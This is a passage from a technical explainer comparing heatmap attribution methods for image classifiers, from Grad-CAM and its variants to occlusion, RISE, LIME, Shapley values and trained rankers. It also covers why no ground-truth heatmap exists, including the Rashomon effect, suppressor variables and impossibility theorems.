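Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by using gradients in place of the final layer's weights:

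1. Run the image through the network, and choose a target class and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Backpropagate the logit as far as that layer. Each cell of each feature map now has a gradient.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is the weight of that map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero with a ReLU.
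6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between neighbouring cells.

Steps 3 to 5 in symbols are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

On the last layer of ResNet-50, every gradient in feature map $k$ equals $w^c_k / Z$. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM, except that negative cells are set to zero and the rest are multiplied by a constant, which cancels when software rescales the map.

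Selvaraju and colleagues justified including the ReLU on grounds of plausibility. They argued that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image, and found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located objects less well.

The name does not always refer to the same computation. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that take the gradient of the probability instead of the logit, and others that discard negative gradients before averaging.

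### Stretching 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels

ResNet-50 turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel region of the image.

Suppose the network relies on a mark 10 pixels wide, and only the cell over the mark has a value of 1, while its neighbours have 0. Interpolation makes the value fall linearly from 1 at the centre of this cell to 0 at the centres of its neighbours, 32 pixels away, so it is still 0.5 at a distance of 16 pixels. The heatmap shows a spot 64 pixels wide, which covers 4,096 pixels, while the mark covers 100. The peak is at the centre of the cell even if the mark is near its corner.

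Zhou and colleagues blamed the low resolution of the 7 × 7 maps for the poor localisation of GoogLeNet, another standard CNN. A modified version with 14 × 14 maps classified slightly worse, but its localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. The modification also added a convolutional layer, so resolution may not explain the whole gain.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate how large a target must be for the map to locate it. A target narrower than a cell can lie between two cell centres, and then no choice of weights will put the peak on it. They recommend at least two cells in each direction, or four cells in total, which is 64 × 64 pixels on a 7 × 7 map. In their experiments on brain scans and photographs, the effect of adding a finer layer changed sign at about this size, between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

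### What the averaged gradient hides

Averaging the gradients gives every cell in a feature map the same weight, even when the cells affect the logit differently. For example, a feature map might have two cells, both with activation 2, which feed the logit through the weights 3 and −1. The first cell contributes 6 and the second −2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and −1 to get 1, and gives both cells a score of 2, even though the second cell lowered the logit.

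Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The two cells now get 6 and 0. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the logit. The proof doesn't justify the step from cells to pixels. The change makes no difference on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because the gradient there is the same across each feature map.

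Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues take an intermediate approach, arranging all the gradients in a matrix and keeping only its strongest spatial patterns. On brain scans, using one layer, the share of the map inside the tumour was 2.19 times what a uniform map would give, against 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. However, the single strongest pattern holds only 30–35% of the gradient's energy (its sum of squares). A map can evidently fit the tumour's outline better while discarding most of the gradient, so the better fit may not mean greater faithfulness.

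Grad-CAM++ addresses a different fault, that Grad-CAM tends to miss some objects when an image contains several of the same class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, explain this with three feature maps of 80 cells, which respond to an object on 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. If the gradient is 1 on these cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of positive gradients. In the form that most software uses, with $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit, the weights are

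$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{k}_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad a^{k}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

In the example this gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much more even. But gradients in real networks are far smaller. Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 ImageNet images through VGG-16 and found that the coefficients $a^k_{ij}$ stayed near 1/2. If every coefficient were 1/2, the weights in the example would be 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same ratio as Grad-CAM's. In practice, Grad-CAM++ is therefore Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of the formula, and a few coefficients in the hundreds of thousands or beyond, where the denominator came close to zero.

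### Maps from shallower layers

The obvious cure for coarse maps is an earlier layer. In a standard CNN the early feature maps have 56 × 56 cells, each covering only 4 × 4 pixels, but they respond to edges and textures, and Grad-CAM maps from them are noisy. In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to make such layers usable. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero:

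$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If two feature maps contribute +6 and −5 to the same cell, HiResCAM gives the cell a score of 1 and LayerCAM gives it 6. LayerCAM therefore exaggerates the importance of cells with mixed evidence.

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues published in 2026, works on top of any of these methods. It computes a map for a shallow layer $l$ and for deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

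$$L^c_{l,\,\text{refined}} = \prod_{l' \geq l} L^c_{l'}$$

The shallow layer supplies the detail, and the deeper layers suppress whatever is irrelevant to the class. With four layers, a pixel that scores 0.9 in every map ends up at 0.66, and one that scores 0.5 in every map ends up at 0.06. RefineCAM cannot recover a region that scores zero in any of the maps.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used their own score, ARCC, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines a pixel-removal test with measures of stability and compactness.

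| Base method | ResNet-18, before → after | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

Refinement helped most methods on the CNNs but hurt several on the transformer. It consistently hurt Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps are already sharp because it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The unrefined maps in the table come from the shallowest layer, where these methods are noisiest, so the table does not show how much RefineCAM improves on an ordinary last-layer map.

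Part of the gain may also come from the way ARCC rewards compact maps. Domeniconi and colleagues compared multiplication with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the same product and so ranks the pixels identically. With Grad-CAM++, multiplication still scored higher, 0.63 against 0.57. The pixel-removal test depends only on the ranking, so this difference must come from the other two components.

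### Score-CAM

Score-CAM keeps the feature maps but not the gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that gradients vanish when the output saturates, and that a feature map with a large Grad-CAM weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect. In one of their examples, three feature maps had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the network was given only the region that each map highlighted, the map with the largest weight raised the target score least.

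Score-CAM therefore enlarges each feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask $H^k$ on the image. The score of the masked image determines the weight:

$$s_k = f_c(x \odot H^k) - f_c(x'), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)}$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The baseline score $f_c(x')$ is the same for every feature map, so it cancels out of the weights. Multiplying by the mask sets the hidden pixels to zero, and the weights do depend on this replacement value. All the weights are positive, so a feature map that counts against the class can only get a small weight.

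Score-CAM runs the network on one masked image per feature map, which means 2,048 images for the last layer of ResNet-50. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it roughly eight times slower than gradient-based methods on their networks.

### Occlusion and RISE

The remaining methods do not use feature maps. We can compare them on a hypothetical image with three parts: a dog's left ear, its right ear and the background. The classifier returns 1 if at least one ear is visible, and 0 otherwise.

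Sliding-window occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, covers one square of the image at a time with a neutral colour and records the drop in the score:

$$R^c_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with window } i \text{ covered})$$

The map's values can be positive or negative. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a window of 32 × 32 pixels needs 49 model calls if it moves 32 pixels at a time, and 625 if it moves 8. If either ear alone is enough to keep the score at 1, a window that covers one ear at a time gives both ears 0. A window large enough to cover both ears would give 1 but blur the map. The window's colour also matters, because a grey window hides little of a grey animal and adds a conspicuous square to an image of snow.

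Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat closely resembled occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computation to produce.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), covers many parts at once. It draws random grids of on and off cells, typically 7 × 7, enlarges them into smooth masks $M_n$, and averages the masks, each weighted by the score it leaves:

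$$R^c_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_n) \, M_n(i)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance that a cell is on. The result is essentially the average score over the masks in which pixel $i$ is visible. With $p = 1/2$, each ear gets 1. The background gets 0.75, because at least one ear is visible in three quarters of the masks. RISE therefore gives an irrelevant pixel the average score over all masks, not zero, and software that rescales the map hides this.

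For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks with VGG-16 and 8,000 with ResNet-50. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports that RISE took 12.8 seconds per image on average, and Grad-CAM++ took 0.013 seconds. RISE's coarse grid also favours round, smooth regions, and Møller and colleagues suspect this is why it did badly on two networks that process the image in patches.

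### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) first divides the image into segments of similar colour. It makes copies in which a random selection of segments is hidden, and fits a linear function to the scores:

$$\min_{w} \sum_n \pi(z_n) \Big( f_c(x_{z_n}) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{n,i} \Big)^2$$

The list $z_n$ has a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every hidden one, and $x_{z_n}$ is the corresponding image. The function $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the signed score of segment $i$. Each copy requires one model call, and the standard software makes 1,000 copies by default.

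If all eight combinations of visible and hidden parts count equally, LIME gives each ear 0.5, the background 0, and the constant $w_0$ 0.25. The linear model then predicts 1.25 for the whole image, although the true score is 1, because no linear model fits an "either or" exactly. If $\pi$ gives much more weight to nearly intact copies, the ears' scores fall towards zero, as with occlusion. The choice of $\pi$ can therefore determine whether the ears receive substantial scores, even with the same network and segments.

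Every pixel in a segment has the same score. If a segment contains both an ear and part of the wall behind it, that part of the wall gets the ear's score too. The usual software fills a hidden segment with the segment's average colour. This removes texture but leaves colour, so it barely changes a segment that was already uniform.

Shapley values use the same segments, but define the score of a segment through all the orders in which one could reveal them. For $n$ segments, with $v(S)$ for the network's score when only the segments in $S$ are visible,

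$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

Whichever ear appears first raises the classifier's score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 and the background gets 0. These attributions satisfy completeness, but they do not show how the ears interact. If the classifier needed both ears, each would still get 0.5, whereas occlusion would give each 1.

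Segmentation can affect a segment's Shapley value even when that segment stays the same. Suppose the software cuts the right ear in two, and either half is enough for the classifier. The three interchangeable pieces now get 1/3 each. The left ear's value has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

The exact formula needs $2^n$ model calls, about $10^{15}$ for 50 segments. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) estimates the values with LIME's linear fit and a particular choice of $\pi$:

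$$\pi(z) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|z|} \, |z| \, (n - |z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of visible segments. The weight is infinite when all or none are visible, which forces the fitted line to match the scores of the full image and the baseline. The user chooses how many copies to sample, often thousands, and sampling adds random error. In Domeniconi and colleagues' test on four networks, LIME scored between 0.14 and 0.26 on ARCC, and KernelSHAP scored between 0.18 and 0.25. These scores are low, but dividing the image into different segments could change them.

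### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) search for a mask directly. One version looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

$$\min_{m} \; f_c\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x'\big) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i)$$

The mask $m$ has values between 0 (replaced by the baseline $x'$) and 1 (kept). A larger $\lambda$ penalizes removal more heavily, which makes the removed region smaller. A related version fixes the area, say at 10% of the image, and searches for the region that best preserves the score. In the example, the removing mask has to cover both ears, while the smallest preserving mask shows only one. Which ear it shows is arbitrary, so the network may still use a region that is missing from such a map.

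The search takes several hundred steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass. Unlike LIME and RISE, it requires gradients. Without a smoothness constraint, it may find scattered pixels that happen to disrupt the network's prediction. Møller and colleagues report that computing a smooth mask with a fixed area of 10% took 4.7 seconds per image. They add that these masks select a set of pixels but don't rank the pixels within it.

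### Networks trained to rank pixels

Two methods from 2026 train a second network to produce the heatmap. Both start from the insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. These scores are hard to optimise by gradient descent because a tiny change to the heatmap either leaves the ranking unchanged or abruptly swaps two pixels.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, replace the sorting with a smooth approximation in which a region can partly occupy several ranks. Their method, AHA, minimises

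$$\mathcal{L} = \text{deletion} - \text{insertion}$$

plus a small penalty on isolated bright pixels. During training it ranks the cells of a grid whose size varies at random between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28, and it evaluates 16 points on each curve. Training covers the ImageNet training set once, which amounts to roughly 40 million calls to the network under explanation. After that, a heatmap takes 0.016 seconds. An earlier method that optimises the order of patches separately for each image took 13.6 seconds.

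On a transformer, AHA scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion. The best competitor, which removes random sets of patches, was slightly worse on deletion (0.142) and better on insertion (0.638). With three extra optimisation steps on each test image, AHA beat it on both, scoring 0.12 and 0.65. The heatmaps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues count as an advantage. But AHA processes the image with DINOv3, a separate vision model, so the sharp outlines may reflect what DINOv3 learned about objects.

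Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, instead builds the heatmap from the internal activations of the network under explanation. For each training image it draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, fills in the rest, and maximises the probability of the class that the network originally predicted:

$$\min \; -f_c\big(m_k \odot x + (1 - m_k) \odot x'\big)$$

Adding random noise to the ranking varies the order during training. The filling is black, blurred or random, so that Ra-NEM does not adapt to just one type. With 10,000 images, ten passes and six values of $k$ per image, training takes 600,000 masked calls, as many as RISE with 8,000 masks needs for 75 images.

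Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. But on VGG-16, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Changing the filling used in the test from black to a blur lowered Ra-NEM's score on ConvNeXt from 0.466 to 0.261, though Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients with every filling. Because both methods optimise the scores used to evaluate them, high scores are weaker evidence for them than for other methods.

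A single ranking also can't always capture which sets of segments score best. Suppose segment A alone gives a score of 0.6, and segments B and C give 1 together but 0 separately. The best single segment is A, and the best pair is B and C, but a ranking that puts A first can't have B and C as its top two. A single ranking therefore assumes that the best sets are nested, meaning that each one contains the smaller ones. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real networks probably violate this assumption, and note that any method that draws one heatmap per prediction makes it implicitly.

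### The methods side by side

The costs are per image. "Fill" means the value that replaces hidden pixels.

| Method | Access needed | Finest detail | Sign | Cost | Main free choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | Pixel | Usually unsigned | 1 backward pass | Logit or probability |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Pixel | Same as the averaged map | About 50 backward passes | Noise level |
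| Guided Backpropagation | Gradients, every ReLU | Pixel | Misses evidence against the class | 1 backward pass | Target layer or class |
| Input×Gradient, LRP, DeepLIFT | Gradients or all layers | Pixel | Signed | 1 backward pass | Baseline, propagation rules |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Pixel | Signed | 20–300 backward passes | Baseline, path |
| CAM | Last feature maps, final weights | Cell, often 32 × 32 pixels | Signed | 1 forward pass | Few, but needs a suitable architecture |
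| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, LayerCAM | Feature maps, gradients | Cell | Positive only | 1 backward pass | Layer |
| RefineCAM | As for its base method | Cell of the shallowest layer, often 4 × 4 pixels | Positive only | Base method on each layer | Base method, layers |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps | Cell | Positive only | 1 call per feature map | Layer, fill |
| Occlusion | Scores | Window and step | Signed | 49–625 calls in the example | Window, step, fill |
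| RISE | Scores | Cell of the random grid | Positive only | 4,000–8,000 calls | Grid, number of masks, fill |
| LIME | Scores | Segment | Signed | About 1,000 calls | Segments, weighting, fill |
| Shapley values | Scores | Segment | Signed | $2^n$ calls, or thousands if sampled | Segments, baseline, sample size |
| Optimised masks | Gradients | Depends on smoothing | Positive only | Hundreds of forward and backward passes | Area or λ, smoothness, fill |
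| AHA, Ra-NEM | Gradients during training | Pixel | Order only | 1 forward pass after training | Training images, fill, second network |

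## Why there is no ready-made correct heatmap

The methods described so far often give different heatmaps for the same prediction, and there is no ready-made correct heatmap to check them against, for two reasons. First, nobody knows what a trained network relies on. All its weights are available, but ResNet-50 has about 25 million of them, and reading them doesn't reveal whether the network recognises cows by the animal or by the grass. Second, even if we understood the network completely, we would still have to choose among several reasonable ways to reduce a known function to one number per pixel.

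### Three answers for one known function

Suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier's score is the larger of the two values, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Both pixels are 1, and the baseline is 0 for both. The score is 1 if at least one pixel is present and 0 if both are missing. Nothing about this function is hidden, but three common procedures score the pixels differently:

| Procedure | Calculation for pixel 1 | Scores of the two pixels | Question |
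|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one pixel from the image | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0 | 0, 0 | Does the output need this pixel when the other is there? |
| Add one pixel to the baseline | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 | 1, 1 | Is this pixel enough by itself? |
| Shapley values | Average of the two results above | ½, ½ | What is this pixel's share of the total change? |

Each answer is correct for a different question. Suppose the pixels are two marks on an X-ray, and either one is enough to make the network predict pneumonia. An engineer who asks whether erasing the left mark would change this prediction should get 0. If the engineer instead asks whether the left mark alone could trigger the prediction, the answer is 1, and 0 would be badly misleading.

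Only the Shapley values add up to the total change of 1, as completeness requires. But as with the dog's ears, the Shapley values would be the same if the classifier needed both pixels, while the score from adding one pixel to the baseline would change to 0.

Integrated Gradients is not well defined here. Its path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the function has a kink wherever the two values are equal, so the gradient is undefined along the whole path. The scores therefore depend on how the function is programmed. If it is written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with the usual convention that the gradient of ReLU at zero is 0, pixel 1 gets a score of 0 and pixel 2 gets a score of 1.

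*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where each of several causes is enough to produce the same result. It argues that such cases are common in neural networks and cites experiments in which disabling one component changed little because others compensated.

### Equally accurate networks can use different features

For a trained network, high accuracy shows that it found some useful features, but not which ones. Suppose that both pixels always equal the label, which is 0 or 1. Here are three classifiers that never make a mistake on such data:

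| Classifier | Contributions when both pixels are 1 | Output for the edited image (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½, ½ | ½ |

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. No ordinary test image can distinguish the three classifiers, just as none could show whether Geirhos and colleagues' network was using the shape or the position of the stars. The edited image can distinguish them, but images like it never occur in the data, and a real network's response to an out-of-distribution input may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

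The features a model uses can depend on details of its training. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note that Lasso, a method of fitting linear models that pushes many weights to zero, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Elastic Net, a similar method, spreads the weight over the group.

The same uncertainty remains when researchers build their own test images, because the network may ignore a planted feature or use only part of it. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) accept that a network that uses only some of the informative pixels is as correct as one that uses them all.

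*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns the Rashomon effect into a theorem, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. It shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. If one accurate model relies more on $x_1$ and another more on $x_2$, a faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it can't be stable. Leaving the two features tied is the only way to avoid this conflict, but then the ranking is incomplete. This is a serious limit for a scientist who wants to learn from a model which features matter in general. It is less of a problem for someone auditing one particular network, because its heatmap doesn't have to match a retrained copy's.

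### Suppressor variables

A network may also have good reason to use a pixel that contains no information about the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

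A classifier that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, and one that sees only $x_1$ makes mistakes when the noise is large. The best classifier that sees both is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, cancelling the noise and recovering the label exactly.

For example, if the label is 1 and the noise is −3, then $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$. With a baseline of 0, the contributions are −2 and 3, which add up to the correct output of 1. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give these numbers because the function is linear. The heatmap therefore shows $x_2$, which is pure noise, as strong evidence for the class, and $x_1$, the only pixel that carries information about the label, as evidence against the class.

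Features like $x_2$ are called suppressor variables, because the model uses them to suppress noise in other features. The weight on a suppressor can even exceed the weight on the informative feature. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the ratio of the best weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

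With $c = 0.9$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. A patch of background shows how bright the scene is, and the network can use it to correct the brightness of the object. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. It is unclear how often suppressors occur in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the size of their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

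### Should a heatmap highlight a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues think an attribution method should give a feature a non-zero score only if that feature, on its own, is statistically associated with the label, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. They call this the statistical association property. Without it, they argue, people will draw the wrong conclusions. A doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. An auditor may conclude that a hiring model discriminates by sex when it uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature.

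They also question what it means to say that the model "uses" $x_2$. If the noise changes in the real world, say because a cloud passes, both features change together and the output stays the same.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, define relevance by the function instead. They treat the algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish them from the properties of the real object. Under this definition, the experiment is to edit $x_2$ in the image file and leave $x_1$ alone, whereas the other camp would intervene on the scene. Editing $x_2$ changes the output, so $x_2$ is relevant.

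Janzing and colleagues also show what can go wrong when scores reflect correlations in the data. Suppose a function returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If we compute Shapley values by inferring a missing feature from the other one, $x_2$ gets a score of ¼ when both are 1, although the function ignores it. If we fill in the missing feature independently of the other one, $x_2$ gets 0.

The statistical association property also wrongly rules out pixels that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two pixels is on, and each pixel is on half the time. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so the property would forbid highlighting either, yet together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that looking at features one at a time is not enough, and propose a version of Shapley values that accounts for which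 variables cause which. In their example, a high-carbohydrate breakfast and diabetes both raise blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values count the breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. The new version gives the breakfast no importance. But the method requires knowing the causal structure, which is rarely available for the pixels of a photograph.

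Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate five senses in which a feature can be relevant. Applied to the examples above, they give different verdicts:

| Sense of "relevant" | Suppressor | Copy that the model ignores | One pixel of the "exactly one" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: the model's output depends on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marginal: it is associated with the label by itself | No | Yes | No |
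| Conditional: it adds information once the other feature is known | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predictive: the best possible model does worse without it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal: setting it changes how often each label occurs | No | No | No |

The table assumes that the label determines both copies, and that the model has learned the "exactly one" pattern. For the last entry, switching the pixel flips the label of every image, but it flips as many labels one way as the other, so the overall frequencies stay the same.

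Raskutti and colleagues say that researchers should compare methods only if the methods target the same sense of relevance, and they do not look for a universally correct definition. Chen and colleagues also argue that the choice of definition depends on the application, and they give two examples. To lower loan applicants' predicted risk of default, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from Shapley values that follow the function than when it came from Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model. There, the Shapley values that follow the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes.

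If the question is what the network used, the functional sense is appropriate, and a faithful heatmap has to show the suppressor. Leaving it out would hide a real weakness, because covering that patch of background would make the classifier fail. People reading the map still face the problem Haufe and colleagues warned about, that a bright pixel need not be evidence of the class. A benchmark that counts every highlighted background pixel as an error, as XAI-TRIS does, may also penalise a heatmap for correctly showing what the network relies on.

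### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether users can infer a model's behaviour from attribution scores. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by at most δ from its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score that its own effect would get alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both qualify.
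- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of ±δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that show either response within this range and are made of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the two responses on the basis of the scores satisfies

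$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a rule uses attribution scores to decide which of two responses a model has. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right over all models with the first response, and its specificity is its lowest chance over all models with the second. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and in the worst case using the scores is no better than that.

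Three models with a single feature illustrate the problem. Let the feature be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.1. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). Model A returns the feature itself, so its score is 1. Model B rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Its score is also 1, although a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C behaves exactly like A between 0.9 and 1.1 but returns 1 at the baseline, so its score is 0. The score depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, even though the question is how the output changes near the input.

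The theorem shows that users have no guarantee of being able to infer a model's local behaviour from the scores unless they know more about the model. Some later summaries are too broad. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements in the theorem.

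Several options remain. Most methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The plain gradient answers the question reliably if δ is small enough. It is also possible to skip the scores and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would show whether a model is sensitive to a 10-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. However, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

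The theorem concerns the worst case, so the team also trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including three of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and tested them by changing single features by up to 10% of their range. On the images, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the network's response and at identifying sensitive pixels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, though they sometimes did much better on tabular data. The test is harsh for heatmaps because it changes single pixels, while users usually want to know about regions. The SHAP software also hides groups of pixels, so its scores were not designed to describe a small change in one pixel.

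*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result. Scores for individual features cannot describe very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but scores for groups of features can. For example, the maximum of two pixels is 1 when either pixel or both are 1. Each pixel would need a score of 1, but the two scores would then add up to 2.

### Conflicting explanations in practice

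Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they often got conflicting results. Most looked for differences in the top five to ten features, their order, or the signs of their scores. Nearly all thought the raw values could not be compared between methods.

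The team then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The samples are small, but the result is plausible because the methods' outputs reveal little about their assumptions. Two methods may disagree and both be correct, as with removing and adding a pixel in the first example. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are correct, since they can share an unsuitable baseline.

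### Which question does the heatmap answer?

Haufe and colleagues trace such confusion to the habit of inventing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs can be dropped. No single explanation answers all three questions, so Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before designing the method.

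Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, make a similar argument for images. They classify questions by their reference frame (whether the user wants to compare the class with an alternative) and by their granularity (whether the user is asking about a single class or a group of classes):

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Why husky? | Why dog? |
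| Comparison | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Mixed questions are possible too, such as "why husky and not another dog?".

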